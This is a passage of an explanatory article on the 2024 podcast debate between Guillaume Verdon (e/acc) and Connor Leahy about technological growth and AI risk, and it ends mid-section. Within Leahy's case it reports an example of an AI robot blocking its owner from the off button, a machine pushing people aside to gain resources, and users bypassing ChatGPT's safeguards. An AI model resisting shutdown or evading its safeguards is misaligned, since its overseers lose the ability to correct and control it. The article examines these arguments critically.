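# The 2024 debate between Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy on technological growth and AI risk

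## The two speakers and the recording

Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, released on 3 February 2024, is a three-hour podcast debate between Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a chip company, and Connor Leahy, who then ran an AI safety company. Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, had co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants technology and the economy to advance as fast as possible. Leahy holds that a civilisation which keeps inventing more powerful technology without better means of handling it will eventually invent something that kills everyone, and he regards AI as the most pressing case. They argued about AI for part of the debate, and also about entropy, leaded petrol, the blueprints of a fighter jet, war and regulation.

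### Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism

Verdon came to AI through physics. According to Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Beff Jezos*, he holds a doctorate in applied quantum physics and was a pioneer of TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for machine learning on quantum computers. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduced him as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, the company's laboratory for long-shot projects, where he worked under the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. In 2022 Verdon founded Extropic, which designs chips that use the randomness of physical processes to run generative AI. The company hopes they will need far less energy than ordinary processors.

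Verdon also posted on Twitter (now X) as Beff Jezos. In March 2023, when few people knew who ran the account, he took part in an online conversation, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *Grimes v. e/acc* (2023). Speaking as Beff, he said he started e/acc partly because he thought the ideas of "doomers" (slang for people who expect AI to destroy humanity) and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) did more damage than people liked to admit. He said these ideas left some believers depressed or suicidal. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a magazine article on the movement, e/acc comes across as surer of its enemies, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, than of its aims. Its followers called people who wanted to slow things down "decels", a term Fortune (2023) picked up in its coverage.

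Verdon remained anonymous until 1 December 2023, when Emily Baker-White (2023) identified him as Jezos in the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*. By then, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", and several dozen Silicon Valley figures had begun to align themselves with the movement. Forbes had compared details that Jezos revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon, and a forensic audio specialist had compared recordings of the two voices. Verdon confirmed the story and used the attention to promote Extropic, which until then had worked in secret.

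Even people who detested his views objected to the unmasking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and broadly shares Leahy's fears, condemned Forbes in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023). In the same post, he interpreted Verdon as believing that the course he advocated would probably end in the death of all humans, and that this would be fine. Mowshowitz thought few of Verdon's followers went that far. From surveys, he estimated that perhaps 15% of the people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles agreed with Verdon on this, but he gave no details of the surveys, so the figure is rough. One commenter on the post passed on a friend's view, which the commenter did not share, that Verdon did not expect AI to kill everyone, since a world with less consciousness would be worth less on his own theory. Verdon founded e/acc, but many people who use the label want something milder,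 such as fewer rules for software companies.

### Connor Leahy and AI safety

Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who was in his late twenties when he debated Verdon. According to his biography in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that trains language models and releases them for free, and then founded Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In the debate he pressed Verdon on whether some designs are too dangerous to publish, although he had helped build one of the best-known groups in open-source AI.

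Some AI safety advocates care mostly about present harms, but the ones e/acc quarrelled with worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a loss from which humanity could never recover. They think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, might cause either, because nobody yet knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. In early 2024, they broadly wanted AI companies to slow down, or governments to make them. Few of them opposed technology in general. Mowshowitz protested that he and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI were far more in favour of nuclear power, and of most other inventions, than the general public, and that "decel" was a silly name for them.

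Both speakers had a professional stake in the question. Verdon was building a company whose chips would make generative AI cheaper to run, and Leahy's company was needed only if AI was hard to control. This isn't evidence against their arguments, but it helps explain why neither man was likely to concede much in public.

### How the debate came about

Most of what is known about the preliminaries comes from Mowshowitz's December post, an opponent's fairly angry account. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had offered to debate Verdon, who refused and accused Patel of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies. Patel then proposed dropping the moderator and streaming the conversation live so that nobody could complain of unfair editing, but Verdon refused again. Verdon had also backed out of an earlier debate with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. He then announced that he would debate Leahy,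 whom Mowshowitz considered a worthy opponent. Bettors on a prediction market put the chance that the debate would happen at 83%. It had no moderator yet, and Mowshowitz suggested Roon, a pseudonymous Twitter personality, or Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the AI safety movement, had doubted that he would have anything to debate with Verdon. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thought they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, and differed only in that Verdon liked the outcome and he did not. If so, debating the facts would be pointless, and only values would be left to debate. A commenter under the post replied that even a debate that ended in agreement on the facts could be worth having.

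In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) granted that Verdon had kept his pledge and thought the forum was fair. The moderator rarely intervened, and Mowshowitz thought he did it well, though another listener would have liked more intervention.

### The recording and its chapters

Tim Scarfe, who runs Machine Learning Street Talk, hosted the debate. The notes he published with it don't include the date or place of recording. The debate was still only a plan in early December 2023, so he must have recorded it in the two months before it came out. London is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for the place, because Conjecture had its office there and the footage from the same day includes an office interview with Leahy and a chapter in which he talks about London.

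The recording has an audio edition and a video edition. The video has a longer opening, so every chapter in it starts 5 minutes 9 seconds later than in the audio. At 1:07:38, for example, a chapter on war begins in the audio edition and the chapter on AI begins in the video edition. Mowshowitz told his readers to skip to about 8:30 to miss the highlights at the beginning, which fits the video edition, so his times are probably video times. From here on, times refer to the audio edition unless stated otherwise.

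The table follows the order of the conversation and uses the show's chapter headings. In those headings, a false vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. "Is vs ought" refers to the philosopher David Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. The F16 is an American fighter jet.

| Audio | Video | Chapter |
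|---|---|---|
| 0:03:35 | 0:08:44 | Debate starts |
| 0:05:08 | 0:10:17 | Should any tech be banned? |
| 0:20:39 | 0:25:48 | Leaded gasoline |
| 0:28:57 | 0:34:06 | False vacuum collapse method? |
| 0:34:56 | 0:40:05 | What if there are dangerous aliens? |
| 0:36:56 | 0:42:05 | Risk tolerances |
| 0:39:26 | 0:44:35 | Optimizing for growth vs value |
| 0:52:38 | 0:57:47 | Is vs ought |
| 1:02:29 | 1:07:38 | AI discussion |
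| 1:07:38 | 1:12:47 | War / global competition |
| 1:11:02 | 1:16:11 | Open source F16 designs |
| 1:20:37 | 1:25:46 | Offense vs defense |
| 1:28:49 | 1:33:58 | Morality / value |
| 1:43:34 | 1:48:43 | What would Connor do |
| 1:50:36 | 1:55:45 | Institutions / regulation |
| 2:26:41 | 2:31:50 | Competition vs regulation dilemma |
| 2:32:50 | 2:37:59 | Existential risks and future planning |
| 2:41:46 | 2:46:55 | Conclusion and reflection |

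The audio file is three hours long, but Scarfe said he had accidentally left a few minutes of silence at the end, so the talk is slightly shorter.

On 21 April 2024 Scarfe released a further 80 minutes of behind-the-scenes footage and interviews from the day of the debate as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy* (2024). The show's paying supporters had already received some of this material. Leahy talks about e/acc, entropy and morality, his colleague Daniel Clothiaux is interviewed separately, and roughly the last 24 minutes are with both debaters. Scarfe attached a disclaimer that the hosts endorsed neither side and considered both views "quite extreme".

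### Which records survive, and how good they are

The recording is the best source on the debate, and the only adequate one for tone, interruptions and who dodged which question. The written records are patchier than one might expect from the length of the discussion about them.

Mowshowitz mentions a transcript, which he used after the debate to rebut a claim that Leahy had called for violence. Comments under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a listener's post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, also quote a machine-made transcript. The software repeatedly dropped the first letter of "AI", which is restored in brackets in the comments, and ran half-sentences together, so that at one point Leahy appears to call the world's leaders "distributed systems". The quotations are therefore good evidence of what Leahy argued but weaker evidence of his exact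 words. All the quoted passages are Leahy's. Readers know Verdon's side mainly from other people's summaries, and most of those people disagreed with him.

The body of the same LessWrong post consists of notes the listener wrote during the debate, with short exchanges laid out like a script. The listener says that the lines are paraphrases, that the conversation was chaotic, and that they hope they did not misunderstand it. In one exchange, Verdon describes e/acc as being about "maximizing the free energy" (the part of a system's energy that can still do work). Commenters immediately objected that this is the reverse of what thermodynamics describes and of what Verdon had written elsewhere. One of them concluded that Verdon had spoken imprecisely, but the listener could just as easily have dropped a word while typing quickly. The listener placed themselves between the two camps, somewhat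 closer to e/acc in practice, and was harsher on Leahy than on Verdon, which makes the notes a useful check on Mowshowitz's.

Mowshowitz took extensive timestamped notes, and he separates Verdon's claims from his own opinions more carefully than most, but his sympathies are still plain. He divided Verdon into several characters, from reasonable to raging, a scheme that affects what a writer notices.

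Machine Learning Street Talk also linked to a map of the debate from the video edition, crediting the Society Library, a non-profit organisation that breaks down public arguments and stores them in databases. Its director, Jamie Joyce, explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Jamie Joyce on The Society Library* that her team links claims and arguments to support larger propositions, producing a diagram of the positions on a disputed question. Such a map can help a reader see which claim was meant to support which, but it is a poor source for what either man said, because turning speech into linked propositions means rewording it and losing the order and the hesitations. Joyce's group has more recently begun to use AI models to collect arguments, according to her introduction in You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis*, and any map made with those models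 would involve another layer of rewording.

After the debate, Leahy explained his questioning technique in writing, and a commenter copied the explanation into the LessWrong thread. It is first-hand evidence of what he meant to do, but he wrote it after he knew how listeners had reacted.

### Where the two men are now

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His worry has not changed much. He told the programme Modern CTO that companies are building systems they say could become more capable than humans, without knowing how to control them.

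Verdon's position is less clear. His speaker biography at Deep Tech Week, undated but online in March 2026, presents him as the founder of Extropic, a title he would keep even if he no longer ran the company. He remains attached to the movement. He appears under both names in an interview for the documentary film *Machine God*, which the physicist Steve Hsu released on his podcast Manifold. The interview's chapters include "Accelerate or Die" and a discussion of whether to pause AI.

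## Verdon's case for growth and adaptation

Verdon thinks that a civilisation is a kind of living thing, and that living things grow or die. He argues that matter tends to arrange itself to find energy and use it up, and that life, intelligence and markets are increasingly clever ways of doing this. In his view, a society that keeps growing and keeps many rival experiments going follows this tendency, while one that plans everything from the top or tries to stand still falls behind and eventually fails. He argued for the practical conclusions in the debate, where Machine Learning Street Talk summarised his side as growth, adaptability and the dangers of over-legislation and centralised control. He had laid out most of the physics earlier, in writing and in an interview.

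### The founding texts of 2022

In May 2022 Verdon, as Beff Jezos, tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism". In the passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", roughly the part of the site where people trade feverish theories half in jest. On 10 July he and the movement's other founder, bayeslord, who was still anonymous at the end of 2023, published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). It sets out their reasoning in a few dozen bullet points. They described the notes as quickly put together, and a single line often makes a claim that would need a paper to defend.

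Verdon explained the same ideas at greater length to the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023, a few weeks before he debated Leahy. The podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* is a better guide to his wording than any surviving written record of the debate.

### Entropy, free energy and the Crooks theorem

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state. Air spread evenly through a room has far more possible arrangements than air crowded into one corner, so molecules moving at random almost always end up spread out. This is why the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise. A tank of petrol holds plenty of free energy, which is energy that can do work. After an engine burns the petrol, the energy still exists as heat in the exhaust and tyres, but it can no longer power the car. Dissipation is this conversion of free energy into waste heat.

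Living things can build order without breaking the rule that total entropy increases. They take in free energy and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than they lower their own. This is textbook physics, and Verdon illustrated it on the Lex Fridman Podcast by comparing a person with a rock of similar mass. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, while a rock at the temperature of its surroundings gives off no net heat.

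Verdon leans on something newer. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks proved a theorem about small systems that an outside force pushes away from equilibrium, the settled state in which nothing further changes. Suppose an experimenter pulls open a folded strand of RNA with a laser, then runs the same pull backwards and lets the strand refold. Because molecules jostle the strand at random, the work this takes is slightly different each time. The theorem relates the two directions:

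P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

The top of the fraction is the probability that the forward process takes an amount of work W. The bottom is the probability that the reverse process gives the same amount back. ΔF is the change in free energy from start to end, so W − ΔF is the work that the process dissipated, or wasted. T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, kT is about a twentieth of the energy a cell gets from breaking down one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel.

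If a process dissipates 10 kT, the ratio is exp(10), so the forward path is about 22,000 times more likely than its exact reverse. At 20 kT, it is nearly 500 million times more likely. A cooling cup of tea dissipates so many kT that nobody will ever see one warm up on its own. In 2005, Delphine Collin and colleagues ran the RNA experiment and found that the theorem held.

Jezos and bayeslord drew a much larger conclusion, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy. Verdon repeated this to Fridman, saying that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are exponentially more likely. But the Crooks theorem compares a process with its own reversal. It does not rank two different things that might happen next, and Verdon's argument needs such a ranking.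 A sealed can of petrol and air would dissipate a great deal of energy if it burnt, yet it can sit on a shelf for years without a spark.

### England's bound on things that copy themselves

The link from heat to life comes from Jeremy England, a physicist whom both the founding notes and Verdon's interview credit. In 2013, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, England applied the same reasoning about reversals to things that make copies of themselves. The reverse of copying is a copy that falls back into its raw ingredients. If g is the rate at which something copies itself, and δ the rate at which copies fall apart, then

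Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

where Δs is the entropy that each act of copying adds to the copier and its surroundings together, counted in units of k. Take a molecule that copies itself once an hour and lasts about four years, figures close to those England used for a strand of RNA. The ratio g/δ is about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. Each copy must therefore add at least 10.5 units of entropy, most of it usually as heat. England estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off no more than about six times the minimum for its rate of growth, which is impressively close for something so complicated.

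The bound follows from well-tested physics, but it only sets the minimum heat that something must give off to copy itself quickly and last a long time. Giving off heat doesn't imply that something copies itself, since an electric hotplate gives off plenty of heat without reproducing.

England then proposed that matter driven steadily by an outside source of energy tends to drift into shapes that absorb and dissipate that energy well. He called this dissipative adaptation, and the founding notes rest on it. In his account, how likely a system is to end up in one state instead of another depends on how stable the two states are, how easily the system can reach them, and how much energy it dissipates on the way. Dissipation decides the outcome only if the other two factors are roughly equal. England and his colleagues have found the effect in some computer simulations of chemical networks, but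 nobody has shown that life began this way, so Verdon is relying on a respectable conjecture.

### From life to markets

Jezos and bayeslord argued that the universe favours things that copy themselves, because they use more free energy than things that don't. They treated evolution as a special case of this principle and intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since a creature that can spot patterns can find resources within its own lifetime instead of waiting for its descendants to evolve. In their account, consciousness appears when intelligence passes some threshold of scale, as ice appears when water gets cold enough. Groups of conscious creatures form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states. These compete for resources, and markets allocate the resources to whichever meta-organisms are useful to the civilisation as a whole. They concluded that capitalism is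 a form of intelligence, an idea they credited to Nick Land, the British philosopher behind the older accelerationism from which e/acc took its name.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on this chain of reasoning, describes the claimed principle as one that favours "life-like super-organisms, like countries or markets". Some steps in the reasoning are much stronger than others. Evolution by natural selection is very well established, but biologists didn't derive it from thermodynamics, and it doesn't always favour the organism that uses the most energy. When food is short, a microbe that uses it efficiently can outlast one that wastes it. The claim about consciousness is a guess, and the two authors presented it as one, using the word "posited". The step from organisms to companies is an analogy. Companies do compete, and successful ones spread, but a company that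 wastes fuel usually loses to one that saves it.

Verdon's best reply would be that people use the energy they save to do more. The historical record mostly supports this. Engines have become far more efficient since 1800, yet the world now uses more than twenty times as much energy. There are exceptions, such as Britain, whose economy has grown since 2000 while its energy use has fallen.

The terms in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also change between the physics and the movement's aims. At first, matter turns free energy into entropy. Later, civilisation turns free energy into "utility", which, unlike entropy, physicists cannot measure. Verdon seems to have had similar trouble with terms in the debate. If he did speak of maximising free energy, he probably meant the rate at which civilisation dissipates it, as a commenter under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*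 suggested. Leahy answered by asking whether e/acc should then want a false vacuum collapse, which would dissipate more than anything else imaginable. The two men spent a whole chapter of the debate on the is-ought question of whether a tendency in nature gives anyone a reason to help it along.

### Growth as the sign of a healthy civilisation

Much of Verdon's practical case does not depend on the physics. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that people cooperate far more when the economy is growing than when it is shrinking and they have to decide how to divide it. He also said that a larger civilisation could support more people, and that those alive today owe it to those future people to build one. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised to rank civilisations by how much energy they use. He considers staying small risky too,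 because most of the free energy a space-going civilisation could reach lies outside the solar system, and a species that stays on one planet has nowhere else to go if something happens to that planet.

Verdon also believes that pessimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that it makes what it predicts more likely. He argues that if enough talented people decide the future will be worse than the present, they stop building and it becomes worse. He said he started the movement in response to a wave of gloom about technology in late 2021 and early 2022, and meant it to spread optimism as the gloom had spread. This is a sensible point about morale, for start-ups as much as for civilisations. It is weaker when the danger is physical, because believing that something is safe doesn't make it safer.

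### Variety, competition and the trouble with control

Verdon judges a civilisation's health by its growth, and he expects variety to keep it healthy. The argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* draws on the 1930 "fundamental theorem" of the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which holds that natural selection improves a population faster when its members differ more in fitness.

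Suppose half of an economy consists of companies growing at 2% a year and half of companies growing at 8%, so average growth is 5%. The faster companies soon make up a larger share of the economy, which raises average growth at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates (the average squared distance from the mean). Here the variance is 0.03 squared, or 0.0009, so average growth rises by about 0.09 percentage points in the first year. If the companies had grown at 4% and 6%, it would have risen by only 0.01 points. Tripling the spread makes the increase nine times as large, and selection produces no increase if all the companies are identical.

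This arithmetic is sound, and it explains why Verdon objects to rules that make everyone do things the same way. But selection uses up variety, so somebody has to keep supplying more, which is why the founding notes emphasize freedom to experiment. The arithmetic also depends on each failure hurting only the one who fails, as when a company goes bankrupt and its competitors survive. If one failure could take down everybody, more experiments would also mean more chances of that failure. Leahy attacked the argument on this point.

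The other half of the argument is that central control works badly even when the people in charge mean well. Jezos and bayeslord gave several reasons. Planners use crude models to predict what a new rule will do. Societies are chaotic, and the information that reaches the top is incomplete and degraded. Total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because planners would still have to reduce what they saw to terms a human can follow. And corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. Jezos and bayeslord liked the idea of an "archipelago" of small states with different forms of government, competing for members and money, so that rules would vary too.

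Verdon gave Fridman an analogy from quantum computing, his old field. A single stray particle can corrupt a quantum computer's data, so engineers spread each piece of information over many parts of the machine to protect it from local damage. He thinks power should be spread out in the same way. He isn't against hierarchy as such. He said that if all 10,000 people in a company reported directly to the chief executive, no chief executive could keep up, not even an AI. Real companies work because programmers check their own code daily, managers check on programmers weekly, and people higher up look at more, less often. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with many smaller systems close to where the information is, though he admitted that the trend at the time was towards a few very large models.

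### Power in few hands and laws made too early

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the biggest existential risks would be the concentration of AI's power "in the hands of the very few", especially a mixture of government and the companies that control the flow of information. He pictured a cartel that kept AI to itself and might even persuade the public that AI had never existed. He wanted a "separation of AI and state", and freely available models that trail the leading companies' by only a little, so that no one could dominate the market. As an example of fragile power, he cited OpenAI, where a few board members removed the chief executive in November 2023 and nearly brought the company down.

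His fear of early legislation follows from this. Large companies help write the rules and can afford to comply with them, while small rivals can't, so a law meant to improve safety may hand AI to the cartel. According to the listener's paraphrase, he told Leahy in the debate that it was "far too early" for the policies Leahy wanted. Most of the debate's second half was about how open sourcing, war and regulation fit into this.

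Verdon also distrusts the forecasts that make early laws look urgent. When Fridman asked for his probability that AI would kill most or all humans, he declined to give one, citing chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, they are about a thousand times larger after twenty. Verdon argued that nobody can predict civilisation's future in enough detail to estimate the probability of doom, and that evolution has made people imagine frightening futures more readily than good ones. He said the only reliable guide is the physical tendency towards growth.

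Verdon's argument from chaos proves less than he wanted, because chaos makes good futures hard to predict too, and a person who can't estimate a risk can't say that it is small. He was also inconsistent, since a few minutes later he called an AI cartel much more likely than the scenarios that worry people like Leahy. He more fairly demanded that anyone who predicts catastrophe spell out the chain of events leading to it and put a probability on each step.

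### Where humans fit

Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be biological. Verdon called himself a post-humanist. He thinks that intelligence will have to move to other materials if it is to spread to the stars, and that a species afraid of every new branch of its family tree would never have produced humans. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that humanity's successors might be intelligent but unconscious, arguing that unconscious minds would compete less well. They offered no evidence for this claim, and their moral case depends on it, because a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing would have little of what they say they value.

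Verdon was gentler with Fridman, who asked him about Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. He answered that people do the selecting. Companies keep running the AI systems that customers find useful, much as early humans turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that suited them. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI, and it wasn't clear to him that AI alone would beat augmented humans. The comparison with dogs holds only while humans decide which systems to keep, and Hendrycks is worried about what happens once they no longer do.

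### Dangerous aliens

About half an hour into the debate, Leahy asked what should happen if somebody found a way to trigger a false vacuum collapse. Verdon responded by asking what would happen if there were dangerous aliens. The exchange lasted about two minutes, and only the question survives in writing. Judging from its place in the conversation and what Verdon says elsewhere, his point seems to have been that a lack of technology could kill everyone, just as a dangerous technology could. A civilisation that stopped growing to avoid dangerous inventions would be helpless against a stronger one that hadn't stopped, so stopping is also risky.

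Verdon's argument does not depend on aliens. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, which no earlier civilisation could have done. If a large asteroid were on its way, only an advanced society would survive it. Verdon is right that standing still has risks, and anyone who wants to halt technology for good has to say what would happen if such an asteroid came.

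The strength of this argument depends on how large the outside dangers are. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers, including aliens, had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. The real risk per century must be far lower, even allowing for the fact that only survivors can do this calculation. Growth is safer only if it removes more risk than its own inventions add, and the risk it removes looks small over any one century. The argument is therefore strong against stopping forever but weak against a delay of some decades. In the passages commenters quoted, Leahy left open the possibility that better institutions might one day handle what today's can't.

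### What Verdon conceded

Verdon conceded more in the debate than his followers' slogans would suggest. According to the listener's notes in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, he agreed, after a long, roundabout exchange, that it might be right to ban some technologies, and that governments should work on policy and better institutions at some point, though he wouldn't say when. A critic who took his own notes wrote that Verdon briefly admitted he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. Both accounts paraphrase Verdon rather than quote him.

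He had also conceded to Fridman before the debate that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does. He expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He rejected a proposal that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, calling the figure arbitrary and preferring to let each organisation spend what its market required. He favoured some way of certifying that an online account belongs to a human, and he wanted bots to be clearly marked but to have free speech too.

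## Leahy's case that repeated risks end in catastrophe

Leahy's argument started from a broader concern than AI. In the machine-made transcript that commenters quoted on LessWrong, he told Verdon that he talked about AGI more than anything else, but that "the main thing I care about is technology in general". He called this concern the stewardship of technology. He said AGI was its most pressing case, and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons.

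Leahy didn't trust today's institutions or leaders with very powerful technology. He predicted that a civilisation that accelerated without even trying to be careful was certain to have a fatal accident, though it might take a hundred years or a thousand. But he allowed that people could one day build institutions able to handle such technology. The topics that Machine Learning Street Talk lists for its interviews from the same day include "dynamic, competent, and incorruptible institutions", which is the host's wording. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz called Leahy's position consistent and straightforward, and extreme compared with most people's.

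### Why AGI comes first

Leahy explained his fear of AGI more fully about seven months before the debate, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He argued that humans, not chimpanzees, control the planet because intelligence lets humans get what they want. Companies are building steadily smarter machines, and he saw no reason for progress to stop at the level of a brain that runs on 20 watts. Energy, knowledge and other resources are useful for any goal, so he argued that a very capable machine would tend to push aside anyone in its way, without hating them.

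Greenberg asked why people wouldn't just switch an AI off. Leahy's older answer used the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It would stop its owner from reaching the off button because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. By 2023 he thought the simpler answer was that nobody would press the button, because companies' valuations depended on selling these systems widely and hobbyists were running open models on their own computers.

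He also argued that nobody could check what such a system would do. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network is a list of billions of numbers that a training process finds. Leahy said researchers had "no idea" what the numbers meant, then conceded that this was a slight exaggeration. He pointed out that OpenAI had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, but Twitter users had got round its efforts within two hours.

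This is good evidence that developers in 2023 couldn't fully control their products. It is weaker evidence for the most important step in Leahy's argument, from a system that sometimes misbehaves to one that takes over. The coffee robot resists because it has only one goal, and it isn't obvious that a real AGI would be built like that. Leahy replied that no one could look inside and find out.

Leahy was reluctant to describe exactly how the world would end. He said that if he gave a scenario, somebody would find a flaw in one detail and dismiss the whole problem. Verdon wanted such a scenario, but Leahy's main argument doesn't depend on knowing which invention will be fatal.

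### Averages and ruin

Leahy told Verdon that the world was "very non-ergodic" and that "you can die". A process is ergodic if one player who plays for a long time gets the same average result as a large crowd who each play once. Betting pennies on dice is close to ergodic, but a game that can kill the player is not, because a dead player can't keep playing until the results average out.

Suppose that each major invention makes a civilisation 5% richer and has a 1% chance of destroying it. Across a thousand such civilisations, average wealth grows by almost 4% with each invention, even counting the destroyed ones as zero. After 500 inventions the average is about 260 million times its starting level, but only six or seven of the thousand still exist. The average is high because those few survivors are extremely rich, so it is no use to people in any one civilisation who have to decide whether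 to take the risk.

Verdon's argument for variety depends on failures staying local, but Leahy claimed that some technologies are so powerful that a single failure could kill everyone.

### Rolling the dice

About two hours and forty minutes in, Leahy compared this to repeatedly rolling a die. He said he didn't claim to know what would go wrong or when, but that a civilisation that keeps rolling at random, without ever planning to stop or to remove the bad faces from the die, will eventually "roll death". He put no number on the risk of each roll in the passages that listeners wrote down. A real die's one-in-six risk would be far too pessimistic, since it leaves only a 16% chance of surviving ten rolls.

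If every draw carries the same risk p, the chance of surviving n draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares two constant risks with one that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each draw (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%).

| Draws | Constant 1% risk | Constant 0.1% risk | 1% risk, falling by a tenth each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 90% |

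At a constant 1% risk per draw, the chance of survival drops below half at the 69th draw. Making each draw ten times safer only delays this to the 693rd. In the last column, however, the risks from all draws add up to about 10%, so the chance of survival levels off at about 90% however long the game goes on.

Leahy's conclusion therefore depends on whether the risk falls, and how quickly. If it falls too slowly, the sum of the risks grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, though it may be extremely far off. Suppose the risk on each draw is 1% divided by the number of the draw, so that it is 0.01% on the hundredth. The chance of surviving a million draws is then about 87%, so Leahy's word "guaranteed" is too strong for a case like this. It fits much better if inventions grow more powerful while institutions do not improve, because the risk then rises. If the risk starts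 at 1% and rises by a tenth with each draw, the chance of surviving 22 draws is less than half.

Leahy would use better institutions to lower the risk of catastrophe from each invention. (His proposals for governments are covered with the argument about competition and control.) This is also why he worried about speed. Suppose one dangerous invention arrives each year, the first carries a 1% risk, and institutions learn fast enough to cut the risk per invention by a tenth every year. Long-run survival is then about 90%, as in the table. If five arrive each year and institutions learn no faster, it falls to about 61%.

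Verdon could answer that new technology makes the world safer. If each invention cut the risk by a tenth, five inventions a year would be no more dangerous in the long run than one. Only some technologies work this way. Vaccines made later epidemics less dangerous, but nobody has invented anything that makes a nuclear warhead harmless once it has exploded over a city.

### Many threats and many copies

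Leahy's die has no limit on the number of rolls. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) contains a related calculation for a civilisation that faces a fixed number, N, of separate threats. If f₁ is the fraction of civilisations that survive the first threat, f₂ the fraction that survive the second, and so on, then the fraction that survive them all is

f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

The calculation assumes that nobody knows these fractions and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average fraction for each threat is then one half, so before any further evidence, the chance of surviving N threats is 1 in 2ᴺ, or 1 in 32 for five threats and 1 in 1,024 for ten.

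These figures mostly reflect ignorance of the real odds. Treating an unknown danger as a coin toss is a convention, and a threat with a known and tiny probability would barely change the result. Multiplying the odds also assumes that the threats are independent. If a single factor, such as the quality of a civilisation's government, decided how it dealt with all ten threats, half of all civilisations would survive all ten. Leahy blamed the same weak institutions for the danger from nuclear weapons and from AGI, which suggests that the threats are linked. If so, survival is more likely than the multiplication suggests, and good institutions are even more valuable.

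*Survival Strategies* (2008), an analysis of how anything could last indefinitely, proposes another way to avoid eventual catastrophe. It recommends multiple independent copies, provided that the survival of any one counts as success. Suppose three human settlements each have an independent 1% risk of destruction per century, and the survivors always rebuild any that are lost. The chance that all three fail in the same century is one in a million. Over a hundred centuries, the risk of losing everything is about 0.01%, against 63% for a single settlement.

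This is a good argument for two things Verdon wants, variety and expansion into space, but it holds only if the copies are independent. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid that hit Earth. It might not survive a hostile AI that could send copies of itself there by radio, and no colony would survive a false vacuum collapse that reached it. The same analysis ends with a conclusion close to Leahy's idea of stewardship, that a civilisation which wants to last must keep worrying about threats to its survival, including those from within.

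### Bostrom's urn

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

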